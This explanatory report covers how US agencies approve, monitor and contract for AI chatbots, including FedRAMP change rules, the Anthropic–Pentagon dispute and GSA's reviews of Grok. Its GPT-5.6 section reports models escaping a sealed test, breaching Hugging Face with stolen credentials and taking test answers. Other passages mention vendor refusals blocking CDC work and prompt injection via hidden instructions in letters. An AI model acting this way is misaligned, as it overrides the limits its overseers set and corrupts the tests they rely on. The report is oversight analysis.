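In November 2025 the government announced a plan that included GovAI Chat, its own assistant for public servants. Participants in the Copilot trial had worried about depending on one supplier, and GovAI Chat offers models from several. Participants had also been more confident after more training, and agencies must now train all staff in responsible AI use by December 2026. The trial may well have influenced both decisions, though the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing that May, doesn't mention the trial.

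GovAI Chat has much clearer conditions for widening use. An "alpha" trial began on 28 April 2026 for up to 5,000 people, using only OFFICIAL information, the level for routine government work. The GovAI website says that a delegate of the Finance department's chief information security officer must authorise each trial before it begins. Before the larger "beta" trial can start, the programme's board must also decide, with the help of an independent assessment, that the system is ready.

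GovAI planned to widen use in two ways at once during the beta, by admitting up to 20,000 staff from July and allowing information classified up to PROTECTED. The Finance briefing listed accreditation for PROTECTED information as expected in the third quarter of 2026, which could have been as late as September. Admitting the extra users first and adding the sensitive information later would be safer, because the cause of any rise in data spills would be easier to identify.

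The alpha ended on 30 June, but GovAI let participants keep using it until their agencies moved to the beta. This avoided an interruption, but it also meant that the alpha would stay in use if the board took months to decide. The board could still refuse to expand the tool, but thousands of colleagues were already using it, and the government had committed A$166.4 million over three years to expand the GovAI platform and build and pilot the assistant.

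## What happens to an approval when the model changes?

GOV.UK Chat ran on three different models between 2023 and 2025, so the results of the first pilot described a different chatbot from the one tested in the last. Every approval becomes outdated in the same way. The official who signs an authorization to operate (ATO), or accepts the risk of a use, relies on evidence about a system at one moment. The system then changes, often without anyone at the agency deciding to change it.

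The biggest change usually comes when the developer replaces the model. A new model may handle claims better on average but misapply a rule that the old one got right. Adding one line to the system prompt can also do a lot of damage, as Grok's 2025 failure showed. Connecting a new tool, such as the payment system, can turn a mistake in a draft into a wrong payment.

An approval becomes less reliable over time even if the software doesn't change. Caseworkers who were given a chatbot to draft letters start asking it whether an appeal will succeed, a use nobody tested. Attackers find prompts that get past its safeguards and share them. Benefit rates go up in January, and the chatbot may keep quoting December's rates.

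### What a provider must report after certification

FedRAMP has rules for the period after approval, but they cover only security. It used to call this stage "continuous monitoring", but found that most people took the term to mean vulnerability scans. It now calls the provider's duties "ongoing certification", and a provider that neglects them loses its certification. Agencies must still do their own continuous monitoring.

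FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires a report every three months. At Class B and above, the report summarizes recent and planned changes to the certification data, the weaknesses the provider has accepted, and any reportable incidents. It also lists every agency that uses the product directly. Providers at Classes C and D must also hold a quarterly meeting for their agencies, but they choose which parts of the report to discuss.

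The agency must review each report and consider whether the changes affect the risk that its official accepted in the ATO. An agency with 40 cloud services would receive 160 reports a year, so the review could easily become a formality. FedRAMP seems aware of the problem, since it asks providers to avoid the start, middle and end of each quarter so that the reports don't all arrive together.

Security flaws have much shorter deadlines. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets them according to the possible harm to agencies, whether an attacker could probably exploit the flaw, and whether it is reachable from the internet. These are the limits for flaws with the highest harm rating:

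| Flaw | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably exploitable, reachable from the internet | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| Probably exploitable, not reachable from the internet | 8 days | 4 days | 1 day |
| Probably not exploitable | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days |

The limits are looser than they look because the clock starts when the provider evaluates the flaw, a partial fix that lowers the potential harm is enough, and the rule uses "should" where others use "must". The rules as a whole are compulsory from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP brought that date forward from June 2027 after CISA, the civilian cyber security agency, ordered agencies to patch according to risk. In its notice of the change, FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly scans that most older services relied on "insufficient" and said it would revoke the certification of any service not following the new rules after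 7 March 2027.

Security incidents have the shortest reporting deadlines. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a provider used to have one hour to report any incident. The deadline now ranges from 15 minutes for a serious incident in a Class D service to one business day for a minor one in a Class A or B service. The provider then sends further reports until the service has recovered.

### Is a new model a significant change?

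A new model is normally a significant change under FedRAMP's rules, but a mild one. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes by the security risk they add:

| Type of change | Example | Notice to agencies | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal fixes from a regular development cycle | None | Not required |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service | Within 10 business days after finishing | Not required |
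| Transformative | Starting to train on federal customer data | 30 and 10 business days before starting, then again after finishing and after checking | Recommended where the checks need human judgement |
| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service from Class C to Class D | Outside this process | New assessment |

Adding a model counts as an adaptive change as long as the provider doesn't expose federal customer data to new services. The classification doesn't depend on how much the new model differs from the old one, so a slightly faster version and a model with far greater hacking ability could both qualify.

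The provider classifies each change itself and keeps a record that FedRAMP can ask to see. It could plausibly classify a small edit to its own system prompt, or a minor model update, as routine. The benefits office's chatbot would then start writing different letters without any notice of the change.

After an adaptive change, the provider has to verify that existing functions and secure settings still work. In draft guidance from May 2025, FedRAMP told providers they did not need to consult an assessor about such changes. These rules don't require anyone to check the new model's answers. The agency is responsible for that, and Vought's monitoring practice requires it only for high-impact uses.

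Agencies used to approve a change before the provider made it. Under the process in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, which FedRAMP now keeps only for reference, a provider that wanted to add a model sent the agency a request and an assessor's test plan. Once the agency's official approved both, the provider made the change and the assessor tested it. If the official wasn't satisfied with the results, the provider had to fix the problem or go back to the previous version.

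FedRAMP called this process a "devastating bottleneck" that slowed the government's adoption of new technology. The complaint is fair because developers release models every few months, and a service with 20 federal customers could have had to satisfy 20 officials each time. In a February post about the new process, FedRAMP (2026) insisted that it still requires strict change management. But the old approval was also the only step that required someone outside the company to look at a new model before government staff used it, and FedRAMP did not replace that requirement.

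An agency can't easily restore the old approval on its own. FedRAMP's final rules for agencies (2026) require them to let certified services follow FedRAMP's rules. The May preview of those rules also barred agencies from adding security requirements unless the agency's head or a delegate found a demonstrable need. FedRAMP can require advance approval of changes, but only under a corrective action plan or similar agreement with the provider. The benefits office can still test a new model and tell its caseworkers not to use it until it passes.

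### GPT-5.6 arrives in an approved product

When ChatGPT Enterprise received its Moderate authorization in April 2026, the newest model OpenAI mentioned in it was GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 followed in July in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most powerful.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that the government tested the new models for weeks before their public release. During that time, only a short list of organizations known to the government could use them. In Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix security flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. It placed Sol's abilities below the "critical" level in its own safety framework.

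OpenAI released the models publicly on 9 July. Federal customers got them one day later, according to an OpenAI spokesperson cited in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. In late July the models reached the Department of Health and Human Services, where several, including Sol, became available to all staff.

Between those dates, news broke of an attack. Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing how well several models, including Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could exploit software flaws, and had loosened their usual safeguards. The models were in a sealed environment without internet access. They used a previously unknown flaw in one of the few services they could reach to get out, then moved through OpenAI's research systems until they found a machine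 with an internet connection.

The models then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test. They broke in using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws, and took the answers from a live database. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI named its models as the source on 21 July. OpenAI said all the evidence suggested the models were trying to finish their task, not to do harm.

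Nextgov/FCW's summary says the federal release came weeks after the attack. By the dates the spokesperson gave, the first federal customers had access six days before anyone disclosed the intrusion. Probably only the health department, which got access in late July, had the chance to consider the news beforehand.

The notice rules would not have helped much. The version that probably applied to OpenAI's FedRAMP pilot certification also allowed ten business days to give notice after an adaptive change. If OpenAI finished adding the models on 10 July, its notice was not due until 24 July, three days after it publicly disclosed the attack.

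Nextgov/FCW reported no new check of the government product, either when the models arrived or after the attack. A source correctly told the publication that the certification applies to the cloud service, so the new models did not need their own. OpenAI had to verify its own settings, and the health department may have run tests it did not announce. But there is no public evidence that anyone outside OpenAI rechecked the product because of what the models had done.

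Amazon at least tells buyers which models an approval covers. In June, AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced approval for those model families in its government cloud, though these are still security approvals.

### How much should the attack worry an agency?

The attack is weak evidence about ordinary use in government, because the models were running with loosened safeguards and Sol worked alongside a stronger model. According to OpenAI, the web version of the government product supports only chat and searches stored pages, so a clerk's chatbot has few means of breaking out. One successful attack also doesn't disprove OpenAI's earlier statement, which was about whether Sol could carry out attacks reliably.

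The risk is higher for an agency that connects the model to its own databases. The models bypassed a limit because it kept them from finishing a task, and the same behavior could cause problems in a benefits office without any sophisticated hacking. A chatbot that lacks permission to open a medical file might find a supervisor's password in an old email and use it. The office should test for this before it connects Sol to the case database, however FedRAMP categorizes the change.

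FedRAMP's incident rules probably didn't apply to the attack either, because they cover only federal customer data, not the answers to a hacking test. An agency that relied on FedRAMP's incident reports might therefore never learn that its model had done something this alarming.

In September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that its advanced models may have gone after government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026). That month GSA also announced a new 27-month agreement to sell ChatGPT to agencies at a 50 per cent discount, so the July attack does not seem to have deterred the government.

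### The warning to slow vendors

At an industry event on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman drew on the attack to criticize companies that say they lack the resources to fix a known, exploitable flaw on the internet within days. "I don't want you in the federal marketplace," he said, adding that such companies shouldn't sell software to anyone. Nextgov/FCW noted that he announced no new enforcement and threatened no particular provider, though FedRAMP had already set the March 2027 date for revoking certifications.

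Waterman is right that slow patching becomes more dangerous as models get better at finding flaws. But the models got out of OpenAI's test, and partly into Hugging Face, through flaws nobody had known about. A two-day deadline can't help with a flaw before someone discovers it, so faster patching would mainly stop the next attacker from using the same route. The warning was also about how vendors defend themselves, and did not address whether an agency should look again at a model that had just attacked another company.

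### Rerunning a fixed test

A provider could meet every FedRAMP deadline while its model's answers got steadily worse. To detect this, the benefits office needs its own checks on the model's behaviour, and it already has the main material for them in its 500 closed cases with agreed answers. It should rerun those cases whenever the model, the system prompt or a connected tool changes, if possible before caseworkers use the new version.

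Because the cases stay the same, the office can compare the two versions case by case, which is more informative than comparing their overall scores. Suppose the old model made 10 mistakes and the new one makes 14, having fixed 6 of the old mistakes and introduced 10 new ones. The difference could well be luck, since two equally good models would produce a split at least that bad about 23 per cent of the time. If the new model instead makes 20 mistakes, having fixed 2 and introduced 12, equally good models would produce a split at least that bad less than 1 per cent of the time, and the office should keep the new model away from claimants until it knows why the model makes more mistakes. In either case, someone should read the new mistakes to see how serious they are.

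The set also needs cases that test conduct:

- letters with hidden instructions
- requests that the chatbot ought to refuse, such as inventing a pretext to reject a claim
- tasks that it can't finish without exceeding its access rights, where the right response is to stop and tell the caseworker

The office can't rely on the provider to tell it when to run the test. It sends 10,000 letters a month, so it would send nearly 4,800 in the ten business days before a notice was due. If the new model doubled the error rate in drafts to 4 per cent, those drafts would contain about 95 extra mistakes, and about 10 would get past the caseworkers. Running 30 cases automatically every morning would catch a sharp change much sooner, especially if the office also records which model version produced each answer.

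A fixed test also becomes less reliable over time. Staff who keep rewriting the system prompt to fix failures on the 500 cases will end up with a chatbot that does better on those cases than on real ones. The office can guard against this by hiding half the cases from whoever edits the prompt and adding some recent claims each quarter. It also has to correct the agreed answers when the law changes.

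### Sampling real work, and deciding when to stop

The test set can't include problems that nobody thought of, so reviewers should also check a random sample of live drafts before caseworkers correct them. Otherwise an attentive caseworker's corrections would hide that the model was getting worse.

Suppose reviewers check 300 drafts a month. At the usual error rate of 2 per cent, they would expect to find six with mistakes. The office could set a warning at nine, which leads to a second sample that week, and suspend the chatbot at 12:

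| True error rate in drafts | Chance of a warning (9 or more) | Chance of suspension (12 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 2% |
| 4% | 85% | 54% |
| 6% | 99% | 95% |

Under these limits, about once in four years the office would suspend a chatbot that had not got worse. With only the suspension limit, it would miss a doubling of the error rate in nearly half of all months, so the warning is useful. A larger sample would make a doubled error rate easier to tell from the normal one but take more of the reviewers' time.

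The office should suspend the chatbot the same day and investigate after a single instance of some failures, such as revealing one claimant's file to another or using a password that nobody gave it. The written plan needs to name the person who can order the suspension, including at weekends.

User reports miss most errors, but they are good at revealing unexpected problems. A caseworker might notice that the chatbot has become curt with people who write in broken English, which a checklist of facts would miss. A button beside each draft makes reporting easy, and a jump in reports right after an update is a good reason to rerun the tests. Reviewers should also note what people ask for. If a tenth of the requests are about appeals, caseworkers have started using the chatbot for something nobody approved.

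If the office suspends a model, it may also be unable to go back to last month's version. According to OpenAI's help page, legacy models are not available through the government programming connection. The page does tell customers to use exactly one numbered version of the company's command-line coding tool, though, so OpenAI can keep software fixed when it chooses to. FedRAMP also lets a provider make significant changes without advance notice in an emergency, so a model could disappear overnight. The office's old letter templates are therefore a safer fallback than an older model.

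### What the logs reveal

Reviewers can't check a draft without seeing the request and the file behind it, so monitoring behaviour means keeping records of sensitive conversations. In the benefits office, these records would contain diagnoses, debts and family disputes. The log would be a second copy of that information, outside the case system and its access rules, and might be more convenient for a thief than the original because it is all in one place.

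The log also exposes staff, since a manager could use it to see who asks basic questions or takes longest over a letter. Caseworkers who expect this may go back to personal chatbot accounts, where the office can't check anything and claimants' data is at greater risk. The office could reduce this problem by separating the reviewers from line managers and banning the use of logs in performance reviews.

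For most letters, it needs to store only the case number, the date, the model version and whether the caseworker changed the draft, which is enough to find and correct affected letters later. It could keep the full text of all conversations for 30 days, in case someone reports a fault, and then delete all but the 300 in the monthly sample. That would leave 3 per cent of the text, though a fault discovered after two months would be harder to investigate. Removing names from the sample would protect claimants further, but would make it harder for reviewers to see whether the chatbot treats people with foreign names differently.

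FedScoop reported that GSA keeps each agency's USAi usage data separate, and privacy is another reason to do so. A central store of every agency's prompts would be an attractive target for attackers, and staff might reasonably object to another agency reading their work.

Rare faults are harder to find when each agency looks for them separately. Suppose a new model reveals private data once in 100,000 prompts, and 25 agencies each send it 20,000 prompts a month. Together the agencies would see the fault about five times a month, but each would see it only about once every five months and might dismiss it as a fluke.

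Agencies could share their review results with GSA without sharing conversations. Each could send the model version, the number of answers its reviewers checked, the number of mistakes of each kind and a short description of any serious failure. FedRAMP already requires providers to circulate an anonymized summary of the feedback and questions on each quarterly report, and some of this information could be shared that way. The benefits office could use the same process to ask whether anyone else's chatbot had started getting deadlines wrong. If the provider's answer was vague, the office could call other customers listed in the report.

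## What can the government demand in the contract?

The benefits office can decide to rerun its 500 cases whenever the model changes, but it can't make the vendor keep the old model running until the test is done. Vought's instructions on testing and monitoring bind agencies, not vendors, so the vendor owes the office only what the contract requires. If the vendor's standard terms forbid automated querying, the office could break the contract by running its own test.

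To carry out its checks, the office needs the right to test the system, advance notice of model changes, prompt reports of incidents, limits on what the vendor does with claimants' data, and the right to suspend the system or end the contract. These terms will be easiest to get before the office signs, while the vendor still wants the sale.

### The purchasing memorandum

The main rules for civilian agencies are in OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22. They apply to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency extends them. They don't cover intelligence agencies, AI in national security systems, or common products such as a word processor that suggests text.

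M-25-22 requires contracts to let the agency evaluate the system regularly, with the vendor providing the necessary access and time. The agency must use test data that it has defined, which the vendor should not be able to see. If the agency lets the vendor run the tests instead, it must watch closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. Contracts must also permanently ban vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial or public AI unless the agency explicitly agrees.

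The rules on model changes are weaker. OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. Agencies "should consider" asking for notice of new features. The benefits office needs these terms most, because FedRAMP's rules don't guarantee it advance notice of a new model. FedRAMP's limits on extra requirements apply only to security, so the office could probably still include an accuracy standard for letters in its contract.

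### The memorandum on "unbiased" AI

In December 2025 the budget office added rules about political bias. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, implements the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and requires new contracts for large language models to address two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and developers don't deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

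The benefits office would want truth-seeking anyway, since a chatbot that flags when someone's income is missing from a file is safer than one that fills in a guess. Neutrality is harder to test. An evaluator can send pairs of prompts, such as requests to argue for and against a tax cut, and compare the answers, but someone still has to decide whether a difference shows bias or reflects the evidence.

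Agencies must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They can also ask for system prompts, details of filters, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

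Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objected that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies weak scrutiny to existing contracts. M-25-22 partly addresses self-evaluation by requiring agencies to test with their own data. The objection about existing contracts is harder to answer, because agencies have to amend them only where practicable, ideally by the next extension. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director renews it, so a contract that doesn't come up for extension until 2028 might never change.

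### GSA's draft clause

GSA tried to turn these policies into standard wording for the companies on its purchasing schedule. It released a first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. On several points it went further than M-25-22:

| Term | M-25-22 | GSA's March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Regular evaluation with the agency's own data | Automated tests of the live system at any time, using benchmarks the vendor has no right to see |
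| New models | Encourages performance standards and rollback | "Reasonable effort" to offer the new model alongside the old one for 30 days, or 15 for minor versions |
| Incidents | No set deadline | A report within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |
| Government data | No training on non-public data without consent | No training for other customers, a log of any human access, and deletion when the contract ends |
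| Suspending and leaving | Portable data, and criteria for ending use where practicable | Suspension until the vendor fixes the problem, and export of data in open formats |

The 30 days of overlap would have helped the benefits office a great deal, because caseworkers could have stayed on the old model until the new one passed its tests. The incident rule would have helped less because, like FedRAMP's, it covered security incidents and not wrong answers. Separately, the draft would have given a vendor seven days to report any change in behaviour it identified that materially increased bias or weakened safeguards.

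The draft also required vendors to let the government use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though the vendor did not have to retrain the model. Refusals learned in training could therefore stay, but a ban in the vendor's terms of service would have had no force. The law firm Baker Botts wrote that the draft overrode vendors' safety policies.

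Vendors' safeguards can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners resolved most of the problem. The episode appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But a ban on discretionary refusals could also remove useful protection, such as a vendor's filter that stops a clerk from generating pretexts to reject claims, because the filter can't distinguish lawful requests from unlawful ones. It would be safer for an agency to have particular filters switched off for the teams that need it and to record each exception.

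### What industry changed

Companies also objected that the March draft made the contractor responsible for every AI provider behind its product. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have to vouch for a large AI developer whose click-through terms it could not negotiate. Companies also objected to the draft's ban on any AI component that a foreign entity had made or controlled, which could have ruled out a lot of ordinary open-source software.

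GSA had planned to add the clause to its contracts in March or April, but postponed it when industry asked for more time to comment, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. It published a revised version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes these changes:

- The government could use a model only for the purposes in the contract, not for any lawful purpose.
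- The clause would apply only to language models that process government data, and not to those built into common commercial products.
- Developers, hosts, integrators and sellers would each have their own duties.
- Vendors would have to "maximize" their use of American models, and incidental foreign components could stay if they posed no security risk.
- Vendors would not have to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets.
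- A vendor would owe the costs of removing a biased system only if it had received written notice and failed to fix the problem.

Most of these changes favour vendors, but the narrower licence also protects the public, because an agency would have to state what it wanted a model for. The revised clause would make the government explain a finding of bias well enough for the vendor to correct it. That requirement is fair, but an agency should disclose only the failed cases and then replace them in its test set.

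The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Comments closed on 3 August, and GSA does not appear to have issued a final version since. For now, agencies have to negotiate such terms themselves, though they can borrow wording from either draft.

### Anthropic's two limits

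FedScoop noted that the March draft's "any lawful" wording echoed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use the models for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used its models.

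In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

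The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company due process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

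But on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. The California ruling did not cancel that designation, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude.

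Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, with no sign of a settlement. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the full court to rehear it.

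The appeals ruling could affect safeguards at other companies. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the judges at the May hearing suggested a model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its vendor were enough to justify finding a risk. Every frontier model is somewhat unpredictable, so a great deal would depend on trust. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology industry group that had backed Anthropic in court, warns that contractors now face more uncertainty. M-26-04 tells civilian agencies to ask vendors which uses of a model are inappropriate. A vendor that fears a frank answer will be held against it may give a vaguer one, leaving the agency knowing less about what the model can't safely do.

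### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a government and Congress can change the law, but nobody elects an AI company, which can rewrite its terms for its own reasons. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. An officer should not have to work out during an operation whether a lawful search counts as "mass surveillance" under a supplier's definition.

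Anthropic's best argument is that it knows what its product can do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions. But he argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On this view, Anthropic was stating its product's limits, as a manufacturer does when it rates a crane for ten tonnes, without trying to make the military's decisions.

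The comparison with a crane works better for weapons than for surveillance. Testers can measure reliability, so a contract could rule out a use until the model passes a test that both sides accept. The objection to mass surveillance would remain even if Claude did it perfectly, because it concerns how much power a government should have over its citizens. Congress is better placed to settle that question, and a law would bind every supplier, whereas Anthropic's terms bind only its own customers. Until Congress acts, a company can decline to sell for a particular use and the Pentagon can decline to buy. The two courts disagreed about how far the Pentagon may go beyond that.

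### Do very low introductory prices help the buyer?

Contract terms are more useful to an agency that could realistically leave its vendor. In 2025, several developers, including xAI, offered agencies their chatbots for a dollar or less. GSA's USAi site was also free at first.

Low prices can make it easier for an agency to leave a vendor. An agency that has paid almost nothing loses little money by switching, and it can afford to try two or three products at once and compare them on its own cases. Switching becomes harder once staff have learned one product and engineers have connected it to the agency's files.

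Suppose the benefits office's vendor raises its price from $1 to $600,000 a year, while a rival offers an equally good chatbot for $400,000. Moving would cost $300,000 for retraining, new connections and another audit. Staying would be $100,000 cheaper over one year, but moving would save $300,000 over three. An office that budgets one year at a time could easily stay with its vendor and overpay.

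Charging the government only $1 also weakens the penalties in the contract. M-26-04 makes compliance a condition of payment, but a vendor loses almost nothing if an agency withholds $1. The vendor may still want a renewal at full price, so the agency's main leverage is the threat not to renew.

In a footnote to M-25-22, OMB suggests favouring vendors that publish uniform prices and avoid minimum spending requirements or "exclusive discounts" that steer agencies towards one supplier. The suggestion is optional, and a discount open to every agency may not count as exclusive. Fixing the renewal price in the original contract, before staff depend on the product, would help more.

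Leaving a vendor takes time even for a very large buyer. According to Bot Mutiny, the Pentagon's order to remove Anthropic's products allowed up to 180 days, although a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department was building its systems to avoid depending on any one AI vendor, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many others to choose from. The benefits office could prepare for a quicker exit by running its 500 cases on a rival's model every quarter, which would cost very little while introductory prices last.

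## What happened when government reviewers warned about Grok?

Elon Musk's company xAI agreed in September 2025 to sell its Grok models to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency, one of the cheapest introductory offers. By then the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly found security problems in Grok that it did not find in rival models. The Pentagon later accepted Grok for classified work and made it available to its whole workforce.

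Press releases and a sworn court statement document the agreements and launches well, but most of what the public knows about the warnings comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (27 February 2026). The article relied heavily on unnamed sources. It quoted a few words from a GSA report, but the reviews themselves do not appear to be public.

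### The first warnings

During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office declined to pursue any use of Grok. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the office had trouble tracing Grok's training data, found its safeguards weak and thought it fell short of federal standards for responsible AI. They also said xAI had not red-teamed Grok enough.

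In November 2024 the NSA conducted a classified review of several language models. According to people familiar with the review, the agency concluded that Grok had security concerns that other models, including Anthropic's Claude, did not. Those people did not say what the concerns were. The NSA did not ban Grok, but its conclusion deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using it. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July, so the NSA almost certainly examined an older version than the ones the government later bought.

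The next warning was public. In July 2025, after an apparent change to its system prompt, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on Musk's social network, X, and posted conspiratorial comments about people with Jewish surnames. xAI apologized and blamed an update to a "code path", meaning software around the model. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with its users. The difference between these explanations matters to a buyer because engineers can remove a bad instruction in minutes, but a model that complies too readily will do so in every product built on it.

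Days later, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies would develop AI workflows for national security missions. A senator called xAI's contract "dangerous" and demanded an explanation in a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *Department of Defense and Grok AI* (2025). The timing is weak evidence that the Pentagon ignored a safety finding, because contracts of this size take months to prepare and xAI's paid for development without approving Grok for any particular use.

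### GSA's test and the 42-cent agreement

GSA had been preparing its own deal with xAI. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* describes a meeting between the two on 4 June 2025 and an xAI service agreement marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25", less than two weeks before Grok's antisemitic posts. Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that the deal collapsed because of the posts. When GSA launched its USAi site in August, it did not include Grok. GSA told FedScoop that a model's absence was not "a final determination".

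The White House may have pushed to reverse the decision. *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, a Particle.news summary of a later Wired report, describes an internal email in which GSA's leaders told staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the purchasing schedule as soon as possible. Grok 3 and Grok 4 then appeared in GSA's online store. According to the summary, internal reviews had taken place, so the email does not show that the White House told GSA to skip them.

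An unnamed GSA official described the testing in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The agency's AI safety team and some of its data scientists analysed Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the July failures, looked for their root cause and tested for systemic bias. They gave the results to the office of GSA's chief data officer, which decided that Grok 4 could be used within the safety team's guidelines. The official did not say what those guidelines required or how Grok 3 had performed.

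The agreement GSA announced that September runs for 18 months, until March 2027. It covers Grok 4 and a newer model, Grok 4 Fast, which the official did not mention among the models tested. GSA approves models by family, so it may have treated the faster version as already covered, although developers often make a model faster by shrinking it or cutting its reasoning time.

The low price made Grok easy to buy but is little evidence of how many civilian agencies used it. The agreement offered an "upgrade path" to subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP and the Pentagon's Impact Levels, which suggests that the basic 42-cent product did not meet those requirements. An agency would have had trouble using it for anything sensitive. Campaigners wrote in early 2026 that federal agencies were using Grok, but did not say how many users it had.

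In October 2025 Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, asked Edward Forst, the nominee to lead GSA, to pause the use of Grok until the Senate received documents on its procurement and any risk assessment. FedScoop's *GSA nominee open to reviewing Grok AI selection process* (2025) reports that Forst declined but promised to meet the team involved and "rectify" the process if it had been incomplete. Forst was head of GSA by the time the agency's own staff warned about Grok.

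### "Unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations"

By February 2026, a GSA team that studies AI had sent senior officials a report on Grok's safety problems. According to The Wall Street Journal, the report found that the failures went beyond unusual requests and showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". The Journal also reported that the concerns reached Forst, as Wilkins summarizes in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*. GSA staff reportedly considered Grok too eager to please and too easy to manipulate.

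A model's configuration is everything that surrounds it in use, typically a system prompt, filters that screen requests and answers, and limits on which files and tools the model can reach. An "unguarded" configuration presumably lacks some or all of these. A model can therefore fail badly in such a test while a finished product built on it passes, and both results can be correct.

Like a normal system prompt, a filter can hide how much two models differ. Suppose that, without filters, one model gives harmful answers to 400 of 1,000 harmful requests and another to 40. A filter that blocks 95 per cent of those answers cuts the figures to 20 and two, and a buyer who sees only the finished products might accept both. If an update switches off the filter, the figures return to 400 and 40.

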